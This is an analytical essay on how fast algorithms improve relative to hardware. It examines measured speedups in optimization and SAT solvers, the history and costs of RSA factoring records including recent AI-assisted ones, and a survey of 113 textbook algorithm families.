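| 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 9 times | 12% | 20 times | 16% |

In the earlier, better-known period, algorithms improved slightly faster than hardware and ended about a factor of two ahead. In the later period they fell behind by about the same factor. Multiplying the speedups from the two periods gives roughly 30,000 for algorithms and 32,000 for hardware. This is only a rough check, because it counts 2001 to 2004 twice and combines tests on different models, but it suggests that algorithms and hardware improved by about the same amount over three decades. The claim that linear programming algorithms beat hardware depends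 on ending the comparison in the early 2000s.

If anything, the later figures overstate the gain from algorithms. Koch and colleagues took most of their models from current benchmarks, which they thought probably favoured the new solvers. They also let the new solvers use up to eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly ran on one, so part of the ninefold gain depends on parallel hardware. Their factor of 20 for hardware comes from running the old code on both a Pentium III and a modern processor. On one set of 33 models, this speedup averaged 21 but ranged from 16 to nearly 47.

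Progress may have sped up since 2020, when none of the leading solvers used graphics processors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites the growing use of graphics processors in linear programming as a sign of continuing progress.

### Mixed integer programming and the unsolved models

For mixed integer programming, the measured rate of improvement depends heavily on how the tester treats models that a solver fails to finish. The best-known result is Bixby's measurement of a speedup of over 29,000 times on 1,852 models (printed as 1,892 in his 2012 article). In late 2007 he compiled twelve releases of CPLEX, from version 1.2 of 1991 to version 11, and ran them on identical machines with a limit of 30,000 seconds per model.

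He then compared each release with the one before it. For each pair, he kept the models that at least one of the two had solved, counted the time limit as the running time when the other had failed, and took the geometric mean of the speedups. He multiplied these means to get the total speedup.

One release, CPLEX 6.5, contributed more than a factor of 10. Bixby explains that it was a systematic attempt to include about thirty years of published theory, almost none of which had reached commercial software by 1998. A yearly rate of improvement measured around 1998 therefore includes gains from old ideas as well as new ones.

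Andrea Lodi, whose study Koch and colleagues review, compared the same two versions, CPLEX 1.2 and CPLEX 11, directly on 1,734 models and reported a geometric mean speedup of 67.9, much lower than 29,000. Over sixteen years, a speedup of 29,000 is equivalent to 90 percent a year, compared with 30 percent for a speedup of 67.9.

For example, suppose three versions of a solver run on two models with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

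| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Model B | unsolved | unsolved | 100 s |

From version 1 to version 2, the speedup is 100, based only on model A because neither version solves model B. From version 2 to version 3, model A shows no gain and model B's time falls from 10,000 to 100 seconds, so the geometric mean speedup is 10. Multiplying the two steps gives a total speedup of 1,000. But comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives a speedup of 100 for each model, and therefore an average of 100.

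The chained method leaves model B out of the step in which solvers made no visible progress on it and counts it in the step in which they did. If both methods used the same fixed set of models and the same rule for failures, they would agree exactly, so the gap between 67.9 and 29,000 must come mostly from differences in which models each comparison counts.

This doesn't make 67.9 the true figure. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15 percent of the 1,852 models within the time limit and CPLEX 11 solved 67 percent, so for about half of the models the old solver's real time is unknown and might be years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar point about Bixby's benchmark, that a time limit makes weak early solvers look faster than they were, so the estimate is conservative. That is correct for a single model, but changing the set of models at each step has the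 opposite effect, which the paper overlooks.

Bixby put hardware progress at 59 percent a year in roughly the same period, so mixed integer algorithms either clearly beat hardware in the 1990s or fell well short of it, depending on the method of averaging. Grace's statement that some of these solvers doubled in speed every year rests on the chained figures, and later claims apparently do too. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, puts the speedup from 1991 to 2015 at 780,000 times. Multiplying Bixby's 29,000 by the factor of 16 that he reported for Gurobi's first few years gives about 470,000 by 2012, so the 780,000 figure looks like an extension of the same chain.

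Other tests give lower rates, and these vary with the period as well as with the method.

| Comparison of mixed integer solvers | Period | Models | Speedup | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11, chained | 1991–2007 | 1,852 | 29,000 | 90% |
| CPLEX 1.2 and 11, direct | 1991–2007 | 1,734 | 67.9 | 30% |
| CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 1997–2002 | 758 | 12 | 64% |
| CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 2002–2012 | 2,928 | 4.7 | 17% |
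| Best commercial solvers | 2001–2020 | 105 | 50 | 22% |

The 1997 to 2002 test includes the 1998 release, which helps explain its high rate. Within each test, the speedup was greatest on hard models. Models that had taken CPLEX 5.0 more than 27 hours were solved an average of 528 times faster, compared with 12 times for the whole set.

Koch and colleagues, whose average speedup rose from 37 to 335 with a longer time limit, also tried penalties. Some testers count an unsolved model as taking several times the time limit. The table shows the team's average speedups on the same 240 models when only the limit and the penalty changed.

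| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | 10 times the limit | 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

If the old solver fails on a share f of the models and the new solver fails on none, multiplying the penalty by 10 multiplies the geometric mean speedup by 10^f. With f at 0.62, that is a factor of about 4. A shorter time limit raises f, which makes the penalty matter more.

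Koch and colleagues therefore kept the unsolved models out of their factor of 50 and reported them separately. The new solvers solved 149 of the 240 models that no old solver could finish in a day on a modern computer, taking 104 seconds on average (again a geometric mean). Dividing a day by 104 seconds would give a speedup of 830, but the team considered this misleading because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed.

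This is the fairest way to present the evidence, but it doesn't give a single rate. The factor of 50, or 22 percent a year, excludes the models on which progress was greatest. For someone who needs to solve one of the 149, going from impossible to two minutes matters more than any average. Five models from a 2003 collection, however, were still unsolved despite substantial effort.

### Recent gains on narrower targets

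Koch and colleagues also noticed that each new idea in mixed integer programming helps a shrinking share of models. Recent work on SAT shows something similar. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) tested a new way for solvers to manage the clauses they learn. On formulas from complex arithmetic circuits, it improved the average score of Kissat, a leading solver, by roughly 40 percent. On the general set from the 2022 SAT competition, it improved the score by 4.7 percent, and Kissat solved 301 formulas instead of 297. How large the advance appears therefore depends on which formulas a paper reports.

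Both figures use PAR-2, the score the SAT Competition uses to rank solvers, according to its *Competition Tracks* page. PAR-2 adds up running times and counts each unsolved formula as twice the time limit. With the usual limit of 5,000 seconds, one failure adds as much to the score as a thousand formulas solved in 10 seconds each. If the tests on the 2022 set used this limit and all 400 formulas, penalties make up about four fifths of Kissat's score. A 40 percent better score does not mean a 40 percent shorter running time, though PAR-2 is a reasonable way to rank solvers in a contest.

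General-purpose solvers have continued to improve in jumps. According to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a new version of Kissat won every category of the main track that year, far ahead of runners-up based on its earlier versions. In July 2026, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reported that the latest main-track winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, had solved 276 formulas. Totals from different years are a poor measure of progress because most of the formulas are new each time.

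Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) offer a better comparison in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, because they ran the winners from 2023 to 2026 on the same type of machine and on 189 families of formulas from over twenty years of competitions. The newest solver, the 2026 winner, scored best on only 21 percent of the families. The 2024 winner scored best on 32 percent, the 2025 winner on 31 percent and the 2023 winner on 17 percent.

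These four solvers were the baseline for the main experiment. Green and colleagues had an AI coding agent write separate solvers from scratch for each family. The agent could test its programs on 80 percent of the formulas, the training set, and the team held back the rest for the final comparison. For each family, the team compared the specialist solvers with whichever of the four winners had done best on the training formulas. The specialist solvers' PAR-2 scores were 12 times better on average, or 5 times better after adding the time needed to check the answers.

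Results for individual families again varied hugely around the average. With checking time left out, specialists did better on 121 of the 189 families and scored more than 1,000 times better on 32 of them. In the worst case, a specialist scored 10,000 times worse than its opponent, because the test set included a formula with scrambled variable names and the agent had seen nothing like it in training. Without that formula, the specialist's score was 14 times better. In another family, a 917-fold advantage became a loss once checking time was counted, because the specialist's proofs were quick to write but slow to verify.

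According to Green and colleagues, the agent combined known techniques and used the structure of each family, but invented no new algorithms. One specialist, for example, recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves by counting that the rooks cannot fit. The improvement would look large in a test of the best available program for each family, but would not appear in a survey of the best known methods. A general-purpose solver that the team built from over a hundred early specialists also won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition, though not the main track overall.

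A full attempt at building a specialist solver cost about $37 on average and took an hour and a half, whereas general-purpose solvers contain decades of work by competing teams. If the showcase domains improved so quickly because experts worked on them, cheap agents could bring similar gains to problems that never attracted a contest. Green and colleagues expect their approach to work where inputs vary in kind, speed is easy to measure and answers are easy to check. SAT meets all three conditions unusually well, so it may be an unusually favourable case for this kind of progress too.

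## Factoring records since the 1970s

Factoring has a longer public record than SAT or linear programming. Around 1970, the largest numbers with no small factors that anyone could factor had about 20 digits. By the time of Grace's report, the record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades and had passed 220 digits. It is now 270 digits.

The table lists some factoring records and the computing time each took. The first two rows come from *General Purpose Factoring Records*, and the latest comes from *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks attacks on RSA encryption. A MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a machine running a million instructions per second, and a core-year is the work done in a year by one processor core. Most of the names give the number's length in decimal digits, but RSA-768 and RSA-896 give it in bits.

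| Number | Digits | Date | Method | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C116 | 116 | 1990 | Quadratic sieve | 275 MIPS-years |
| RSA-120 | 120 | June 1993 | Quadratic sieve | 830 MIPS-years |
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | Number field sieve | almost 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 240 | December 2019 | Number field sieve | 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 | Number field sieve | 2,700 core-years |
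| RSA-260 | 260 | September 2026 | Number field sieve | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | September 2026 | Number field sieve | 30 GPU-years |

The record has grown much more slowly since 2009, by 38 digits in almost 17 years, or 2.3 a year. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored another 270-digit number, RSA-270, in November 2026, but it did not set a record because it is one bit shorter than RSA-896.

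### Why digits mislead

How much work an extra digit adds depends on the method and the size of the number. With trial division, ten more digits can multiply the work by 100,000. With the number field sieve, going from 120 to 130 digits multiplies it by about 4, and going from 240 to 250 digits by about 2.6. A steady gain of 5.5 digits a year therefore doesn't correspond to a steady rate of speedup.

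Record-setters also used about ten thousand times more computation in 2010 than in 1990, so Grace left open how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* gives her overall estimate only "low confidence". The two can be roughly separated using the methods' running-time formulas.

### Three methods built on one idea

To factor a number N, Fermat's method needs two squares whose difference is exactly N. The record-setting methods since 1970 accept two squares whose difference is any multiple of N, and they build these squares from smaller pieces.

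The squares of 41 and 43 can be used to factor 1,649. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, the difference 114² − 80² must be a multiple of 1,649. The largest common divisor of 114 − 80 and 1,649 is 17, so 1,649 = 17 × 97.

The trick works because 32 and 200 have only the small prime factors 2 and 5. Mathematicians call such numbers smooth. A program collects many smooth numbers, then solves a huge system of linear equations to find a subset whose product is a square. In reports of factoring records, these stages are called sieving and the matrix step. Sieving usually takes most of the time.

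In 1970, Michael Morrison and John Brillhart factored a 39-digit number with the continued fraction method. To factor a number N, this method gets small remainders from fractions that approximate the square root of N, and it has to test each remainder separately for small factors. Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve, from 1981, uses values of x² − N instead. If a prime p divides the value at some x, it also divides the values at x + p, x + 2p and so on, so the program can mark all of these at once and skip most of the divisions.

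The number field sieve grew out of a 1988 proposal by John Pollard, and by the early 1990s mathematicians had extended it to general numbers. It works partly in larger number systems that contain roots of polynomials as well as ordinary whole numbers. This makes the numbers that must be smooth much smaller when N is large, and smaller numbers are more likely to be smooth.

The next table gives the standard running-time formula for each method, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table ignores a term in each formula's exponent that vanishes as N grows, so the last two columns are useful for comparisons but are not literal step counts.

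| Method | Running time | 130 digits | 250 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued fraction | exp(1.414 (ln N)^(1/2) (ln ln N)^(1/2)) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10³⁷ |
| Quadratic sieve | exp((ln N)^(1/2) (ln ln N)^(1/2)) | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Number field sieve | exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)) | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10²³ |

The quadratic sieve and the number field sieve need about the same amount of work at 130 digits, but at 250 digits the quadratic sieve needs around 270 times as much. The number field sieve first set the record for general numbers in 1996, with a 130-digit number. Since then, getting much further with the quadratic sieve has taken a great deal of hardware. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* project used it to factor the 155-digit RSA-155 in 2026, running it on graphics processors (GPUs) with more than a million small cores, 27 years after the number field sieve factored the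 same number.

### Predicted work and reported work

Factoring a 250-digit number with the number field sieve takes about a million times as much work as factoring a 130-digit one. The exponent in the sieve's running-time formula is 1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3). It is about 41.05 for 130 digits, where ln N is about 299.3 and ln ln N is 5.70, and 54.89 for 250 digits, where ln N is 575.6 and ln ln N is 6.36. The exponents differ by 13.83, and e^13.83 is about a million.

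The computing time reported for factoring records grew much less than the number field sieve formula predicts. From 116 digits in 1990 to 232 digits in 2009, the formula predicts that work grows by a factor of about 1.4 million, but the work spent on records grew only about ten-thousand-fold. This suggests that the computation needed to factor a 116-digit number fell by a factor of very roughly 140 over the period, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 28 percent a year. Part of that apparent gain may come from the term ignored in the formula rather than from better methods.

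For a 232-digit number the gain is much larger. With the quadratic sieve of 1990, going from 116 to 232 digits would have multiplied the work by about 240 million. The work actually grew ten-thousand-fold, so the gain was about 24,000-fold, or 66 percent a year.

Moore's law, at 41 percent a year, falls between the two results, so it is unclear whether factoring algorithms beat it in these two decades. The higher rate measures the reduction in computation for factoring a 232-digit number, which nobody could have done in 1990.

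Both rates depend on the formulas holding over a long range. Stamm-Wilbrandt timed msieve, a program that uses the quadratic sieve by default, on a single desktop processor. It took 70 seconds to factor a 79-digit number and 13.7 hours to factor the 110-digit RSA-110. That is about 700 times as long, close to the formula's prediction of about 790 times. But 232 digits is far beyond the range tested, so the figure of 24,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

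### Constant factors since the early 1990s

No later method has replaced the number field sieve for record factorizations. Since the mid-1990s, new records have come mostly from better parameters, better code and more hardware. These improvements change only the leading constant, so they would not appear in a survey of asymptotic complexity.

Fabrice Boudot, Pierrick Gaudry, Aurore Guillevic, Nadia Heninger, Emmanuel Thomé and Paul Zimmermann set the 240-digit record in 2019 by factoring RSA-240 with the open-source program CADO-NFS. According to their announcement, which appears in Schneier on Security's *RSA-240 Factored* (2019), sieving took 800 core-years and the matrix step 100. By the formula, RSA-240 is about 2.25 times as hard to factor as RSA-768, so at the efficiency of the 2009 record it would have taken around 4,500 core-years, five times the actual total.

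Some of that fivefold gain came from faster cores. If cores sped up by 16 percent a year, as Koch and colleagues measured on optimization solvers, hardware explains a factor of about 4.5, and software contributed almost nothing. If cores only doubled in speed over the decade, software improved by a factor of 2.5, or 10 percent a year.

The same team also ran a direct test on the discrete logarithm, a related problem that the number field sieve also solves. The previous record, from 2016, was for a 768-bit prime. On the type of machine used for that record, the team's sieving for a 795-bit prime took about 25 percent less time than the 2016 sieving, although the formula makes the larger problem 2.25 times as hard. Better parameters and code had therefore cut the work by a factor of about three in three and a half years, a speedup of about 37 percent a year. The factoring records suggest that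 factoring gained less.

RSA-250 followed in early 2020 with the same software. Sieving took 2,450 core-years and the matrix step took 250, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). That is three times the computing time for RSA-240, slightly more than the 2.6 times the formula predicts.

### The records of 2026

Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, dates the factoring of RSA-260 to 3 September 2026. Lu moved the most computationally intensive parts of CADO-NFS to GPUs, with help from Cognition's AI coding agent Devin, but used no new algorithm. kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, reports that the work took 643 GPU-days for choosing the polynomials, 3,813 for sieving and 467 for the matrix, at a cost equivalent to about $414,000. The matrix had 656 million rows. Lu estimates that he made sieving about ten times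 cheaper than it was with the best publicly known method.

An independent estimate makes a large saving plausible. Before Lu explained his method, Thomé told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. That would be about 8,100 core-years, or 71 million core-hours. Ordinary processors would have matched Lu's bill only at about 0.6 cents per core-hour, well below usual cloud prices.

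It is hard to say whether this counts as progress in hardware or in algorithms. The usual way to separate the two requires timing the old program on the new machine, but the old program did not run on GPUs, and the new code was useless for this job without them.

Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the company's model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) says that Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs and that the run took ten days. So easier engineering and access to large GPU clusters, rather than a new factoring method, explain why records came in quick succession after six years without one.

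### Cheaper attacks on 1024-bit keys

The next prominent target is a 1024-bit number, the size of many older encryption keys. *New Technique Bypasses 1,024-Bit RSA Without Factoring It* (McKay, 2026) cites an estimate of 500,000 to 1 million core-years to factor one. Scaling up from RSA-250 with the formula gives about 540,000 core-years. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that it would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. That would be 900 GPU-years, or roughly $28 million at Lu's cost per GPU-year.

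In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced two results on 1024-bit RSA keys, which its AI agents had found while working with cryptographers. One makes it cheaper to forge digital signatures, and the other to factor the keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). DeepMind still considers keys of 2048 bits or more safe (WATTBA, 2026, *DeepMind*).

The factoring result concerns attacks on many keys at once. An attacker with many numbers of similar size can do part of the number field sieve's work once and reuse it for all of them. The average work per key then falls even if factoring a single number takes as much work as before, so a bulk saving doesn't show that factoring has become easier in the sense measured by the record table. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold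 cut in computing costs from DeepMind's work. Even if all of it applied to factoring one number, it would be another constant-factor improvement, smaller than Lu's.

Attackers can also avoid factoring. In September 2026, researchers from the University of California, San Diego and Inria in Nancy forged signatures for a 1024-bit key with 1,380 core-years of computation. Factoring the key would take several hundred times as much, by the estimate that McKay cites. For someone who only wants to forge a signature, this is a far larger advance than any recent factoring record, but it does not appear in the factoring series because it solves a different problem.

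### Proofs that arrived after the method

The running-time formulas for the sieves long depended on an unproven assumption, that the numbers a sieve produces are smooth about as often as random numbers of the same size. Methods with fully proven running times were much slower. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) gives N^(1/5) as the best earlier bound for a method that makes no random choices. For a 250-digit number that is 10⁵⁰ steps, compared with about 10²⁴ for the number field sieve. In October 2026 Rousseau proved that a method without random choices can run in fewer steps than any fixed power of N, for large enough N.

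A month later Google's AI system Cogentic proved a bound with the number field sieve's exponent of 1/3. The best previous proven bound, from 1992, had the quadratic sieve's exponent of 1/2 (Faisal, *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, 2026). Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, told users that the proof did not make factoring faster (BigGo Finance, *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA*, 2026). A history based on proven bounds would place a major advance in 2026, about three decades after people began to set records with the number field sieve.

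Quantum computers could in principle factor far faster with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that the estimated number of physical qubits needed to factor a 2048-bit key fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019.

A polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers would be a larger advance than any in the table of methods. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed on a rumour that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found one, and BigGo Finance names the Cogentic papers as a likely source. On 1 December, *Is RSA broken?* still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and attributed the year's records to faster engineering.

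## A survey of 113 textbook problems

SAT, linear programming and factoring can't show how fast algorithms for a typical problem improve, however accurately we measure them. To learn that, we need to choose problems without regard to their progress and trace the history of each one. Sherry and Thompson did this in 2021 for 113 algorithm families. About half had barely improved since their first algorithm, while one in seven had improved far more than hardware.

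### Drawing up the list

"How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" covers the 11 subfields that overlapped most across the syllabi of 20 leading computer science departments: combinatorics, statistics and machine learning, cryptography, numerical analysis, databases, operating systems, computer networks, robotics, signal processing, graphics and image processing, and bioinformatics. For each subfield, it uses one widely cited textbook per decade since the 1960s. This gave 57 books, because some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades.

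The survey included a problem if a textbook treated it as a separate topic, for example with a chapter or subheading, and if at least one research paper addressed it directly. The second condition excludes classroom exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The researchers then searched papers, theses, course material and Wikipedia for other algorithms that solve the same problems, and found about eight per family.

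The survey covers only exact algorithms for exactly stated problems. Finding the shortest route through a network qualifies because it has a definite right answer, unlike finding the edges of objects in a photograph. The survey also excludes quantum algorithms and algorithms that give only approximate answers.

Most of the remaining algorithms don't count as improvements, because an algorithm counts only if it lowers the worst-case asymptotic complexity of its family. A method that is ten times faster at every input size doesn't qualify, and neither does one that saves memory or spreads the same work over more processors. By this standard there were 163 improvements in about eighty years, an average of 1.44 per family.

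### From step counts to yearly rates

The size of an improvement is a ratio of step counts for an input of size n, with leading constants dropped:

improvement = steps of the old algorithm ÷ steps of the new algorithm

Sherry and Thompson convert this ratio into a yearly rate with the same compound-growth formula as for solver speedups, improvement^(1/t) − 1, where t is the number of years.

The survey's improvement rates exclude years before 1940. Otherwise a method from ancient Greece would have a rate close to zero, even if it had improved greatly since computers were invented.

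The size n is the number of items in the input, so a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has n = 1 million. The ordinary way of multiplying two N by N matrices takes N³ steps, which makes it an n^1.5 algorithm. The running time for a network can depend separately on the number of points and the number of links. In such cases the researchers looked up the ratios that other papers assume, such as five links per point, and averaged at least three of them.

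The survey counts any move from one exponential or factorial algorithm to another as no improvement. Going from 2^(2n) steps to 2^n steps at n = 1 billion reduces the number of steps by a factor with 300 million digits, but no computer could ever finish either calculation. The survey also excludes three families from the yearly rates, leaving 110, because the formulas for their early and late algorithms were too different to compare.

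### The maximum subarray problem

One of the families they describe in detail is the maximum subarray problem. Given a list of numbers, some of them negative, the task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum. Saint Louis University's *Notes on Maximum Subarray problem* use this list as an example:

31, −41, 59, 26, −53, 58, 97, −93, −23, 84

The best run goes from 59 to 97 and sums to 187. It includes the −53 because that number joins two positive stretches.

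The brute-force method adds up every possible run from scratch. Ten numbers contain 55 runs with 220 terms in total, and the number of terms grows as n³. Ulf Grenander of Brown University found a method that takes n² steps. One simple way to achieve this is to reuse sums, since the sum of a run of five numbers is the sum of the first four plus the fifth.

Michael Shamos cut this to n log n by splitting the list in half. The best run must lie in the left half, lie in the right half or cross the middle. One pass finds the best crossing run, and the same method finds the best run within each half.

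Joseph Kadane's algorithm needs a single pass. It keeps a running total and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, because starting a run with a negative total would only lower its sum. On the example list, the totals are 31, 0, 59, 85, 32, 90, 187, 94, 71 and 155, and the largest, 187, is the answer.

The table shows how long each method takes to process a million numbers on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. The dates come from Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray (Maximum Subarray Problem)*, part of the survey team's online database.

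| Method | Year | Complexity | Steps for n = 1 million | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1977 | n³ | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| Grenander | 1977 | n² | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| Shamos | 1978 | n log n | 2 × 10⁷ | 0.02 seconds |
| Kadane | 1982 | n | 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds |

Algorithm Wiki lists nine algorithms for this problem, but under the survey's rules only these last three complexities count as improvements on brute force. Two later algorithms finish in about log n time by using many processors at once, which doesn't reduce the total work.

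#### Counting the years

Kadane's algorithm needs fewer steps than brute force by a factor of n², which is a million for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillion for a list of a million. The yearly rate of improvement depends heavily on when the measured period ends.

| Years counted | t | Rate at n = 1,000 | Rate at n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the last improvement, 1977–1982 | 5 | about 1,500% | about 25,000% |
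| To the survey's publication, 1977–2021 | 44 | 37% | 87% |

For example, the million-fold gain at n = 1,000 averages a factor of 15.8 a year (10^(6/5)) over five years, but 1.37 a year (10^(6/44)) over 44 years.

Sherry and Thompson define t only as a number of years, and later papers from the same group suggest different end points for the count. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) adapts the formula and defines t as the number of years since the first algorithm, which suggests counting to the present. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) describes its own rates as running from the first algorithm to the current best one.

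The survey's results fit the later end date better. Sherry and Thompson attribute rates above 1,000 percent a year to families that went from exponential-time algorithms to faster ones. The maximum subarray problem has no exponential algorithm in their data, yet with t = 5 its rate would be above 1,000 percent at both sizes. Stopping at the last improvement would also leave no rate for a family whose first and best algorithms appeared in the same year, since t would be zero.

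Counting to the present also makes the result less sensitive to wrong dates, and the date of Kadane's algorithm may well be wrong. Kadane (2023), in *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Subarray Problem*, recalls proposing it on the spot in a late-1970s seminar at Carnegie Mellon, after Shamos presented the problem. Jon Bentley, who taught the seminar with them, wrote it up about five years later in a 1984 article. If the right year is 1979, the gain up to the last improvement for a list of 1,000 numbers is 1,000-fold a year instead of 16-fold, while the rate up to 2021 doesn't change.

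The drawback is that the rate keeps falling after a problem's best algorithm reaches the theoretical limit. Any exact method for this problem needs at least linear time because it has to read every number. For a million numbers, a survey published in 1990 would have found a rate of about 740 percent a year, compared with 87 percent for one published in 2021.

### What the survey found

In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, the draft of the survey, Sherry and Thompson put the total hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold. That is about 32 percent a year over the 39 years of SPECInt data they use as a baseline.

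| Input size | Median family, per year | Families that beat hardware | Of these, not among the 14% with extreme gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% | 4% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% | 16% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% | 29% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, in some cases perhaps because researchers had already found the best possible algorithm. At the other extreme, 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year.

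The families with extreme gains typically started with an exponential algorithm and later got a polynomial one. One example is arranging items in a binary search tree, a branching structure for lookups, so that the average lookup is as short as possible. Twenty items can be arranged in about 6.6 billion trees, and a naive program would check them all. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that takes about n³ steps for n items, or 8,000 for twenty. Hu and Tucker reduced this to n log n in the same year.

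The last column of the table subtracts these families from the share that beat hardware. For inputs of a thousand items, only 4 percent of families, or four or five out of 110, beat hardware without an exponential speedup. So at this size, apart from problems that became feasible for the first time, nearly all gained less from better algorithms than from better hardware.

The median rates reflect modest progress. A family whose only improvement between 1940 and 2019 was from n² to n log n would have yearly rates of 6, 15 and 25 percent at the three sizes, close to the actual medians. The median family need not have this history, since families started at different times.

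#### Larger inputs, larger gains

Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored item most similar to a given one. Better algorithms made it 15 times faster with 100 items and about 4 million times faster with 100 million items. These speedups are almost exactly what you get by reducing the number of steps from n to log n.

In the median family, gains from algorithms exceed gains from hardware only when inputs reach about 1.06 trillion items. Inputs that large exist, since a trillion eight-byte numbers take up eight terabytes, but few programs process one as a single problem. At a billion steps per second, an n² algorithm would need about 32 million years for a trillion items, and 32 years even for a billion. Many of the old algorithms' running times at these sizes are therefore hypothetical, like those of the old solvers on integer programming models they could not finish in a day.

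The input size a writer quotes therefore changes the message. Sherry and Thompson write in their introduction that 30 to 43 percent of families matched or beat hardware on "moderate-sized problems", but 43 percent is the figure for a billion items, and the figure for a thousand is 18 percent. In MIT's announcement of the survey, *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, Gordon (2021) gives the 43 percent for large problems and the 14 percent with extreme gains, but doesn't mention that about half of the families hardly improved.

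#### A peak in the 1970s

Hardware improved fairly smoothly, but algorithms improve in rare jumps. To estimate how often these jumps happen, Sherry and Thompson divided the number of algorithm families that moved from one complexity class to another by the number that could have moved, for each year from 1940 to 2019. They then averaged the yearly results. A family with a cubic algorithm had a 1.55 percent chance per year of getting a quadratic one, and a family with a quadratic algorithm had a 0.5 percent chance per year of getting a linear one. If these odds stayed constant, the chances over forty years would be about 46 percent for the move from cubic to quadratic and 18 percent for the move from quadratic to linear.

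In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new algorithm families and improved 34 percent of those already known. Both rates fell in later decades. Liu (2021), who worked with Sherry and Thompson, then examined whether researchers had run out of room for improvement.

This decline makes the survey's long-run averages a poor guide to current progress. The maximum subarray problem improved by an average of 87 percent a year for an input of a million numbers, but all of that progress happened within five years. The median of 15 percent a year is also too high to use as the current rate, because it averages in the 1970s, when discoveries were more frequent.

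### Does it matter that the survey ignores constants?

The survey would overstate progress if algorithms with lower complexity usually had much larger leading constants. Fast matrix multiplication is the standard example of an algorithm with such a constant.

Sherry and Thompson tested for it by counting steps in more detail. Only 11 percent of the papers stated how many steps their algorithm takes, so the researchers worked out most of the counts from pseudocode, the informal program outlines in papers and textbooks. Counting sort, for example, has complexity O(n), but its pseudocode contains four loops over the data, so they counted 4n steps.

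This gave counts for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families. For n = 1 million, the improvement was nearly the same with or without constants. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants fell by 28 percent on average.

The maximum subarray problem shows why constants rarely matter much for the yearly rate. For n numbers, brute force takes about n³/6 additions, while Kadane's algorithm takes 3n steps, one addition and two comparisons per number. Including these constants makes the improvement 18 times smaller, but the yearly rate over 44 years falls only from 87 to 75 percent for a million numbers. For a thousand numbers, the drop is proportionally larger, from 37 to 28 percent, which moves the problem from above the hardware baseline to below it.

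The missing 35 percent of families are probably not a random sample. Sherry and Thompson acknowledge that complicated algorithms, such as those for matrix multiplication, may both have large constants and be harder to count. The test supports their results for simpler algorithms, but large constants could still be common among the most complicated ones.

Even a correct step count doesn't measure running time. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* attributes the numpy library's 3,000-fold speed advantage over a plain Python loop largely to compiled code and better use of the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Fewer steps probably explain little of the gain, so a survey of complexity would miss nearly all of it.

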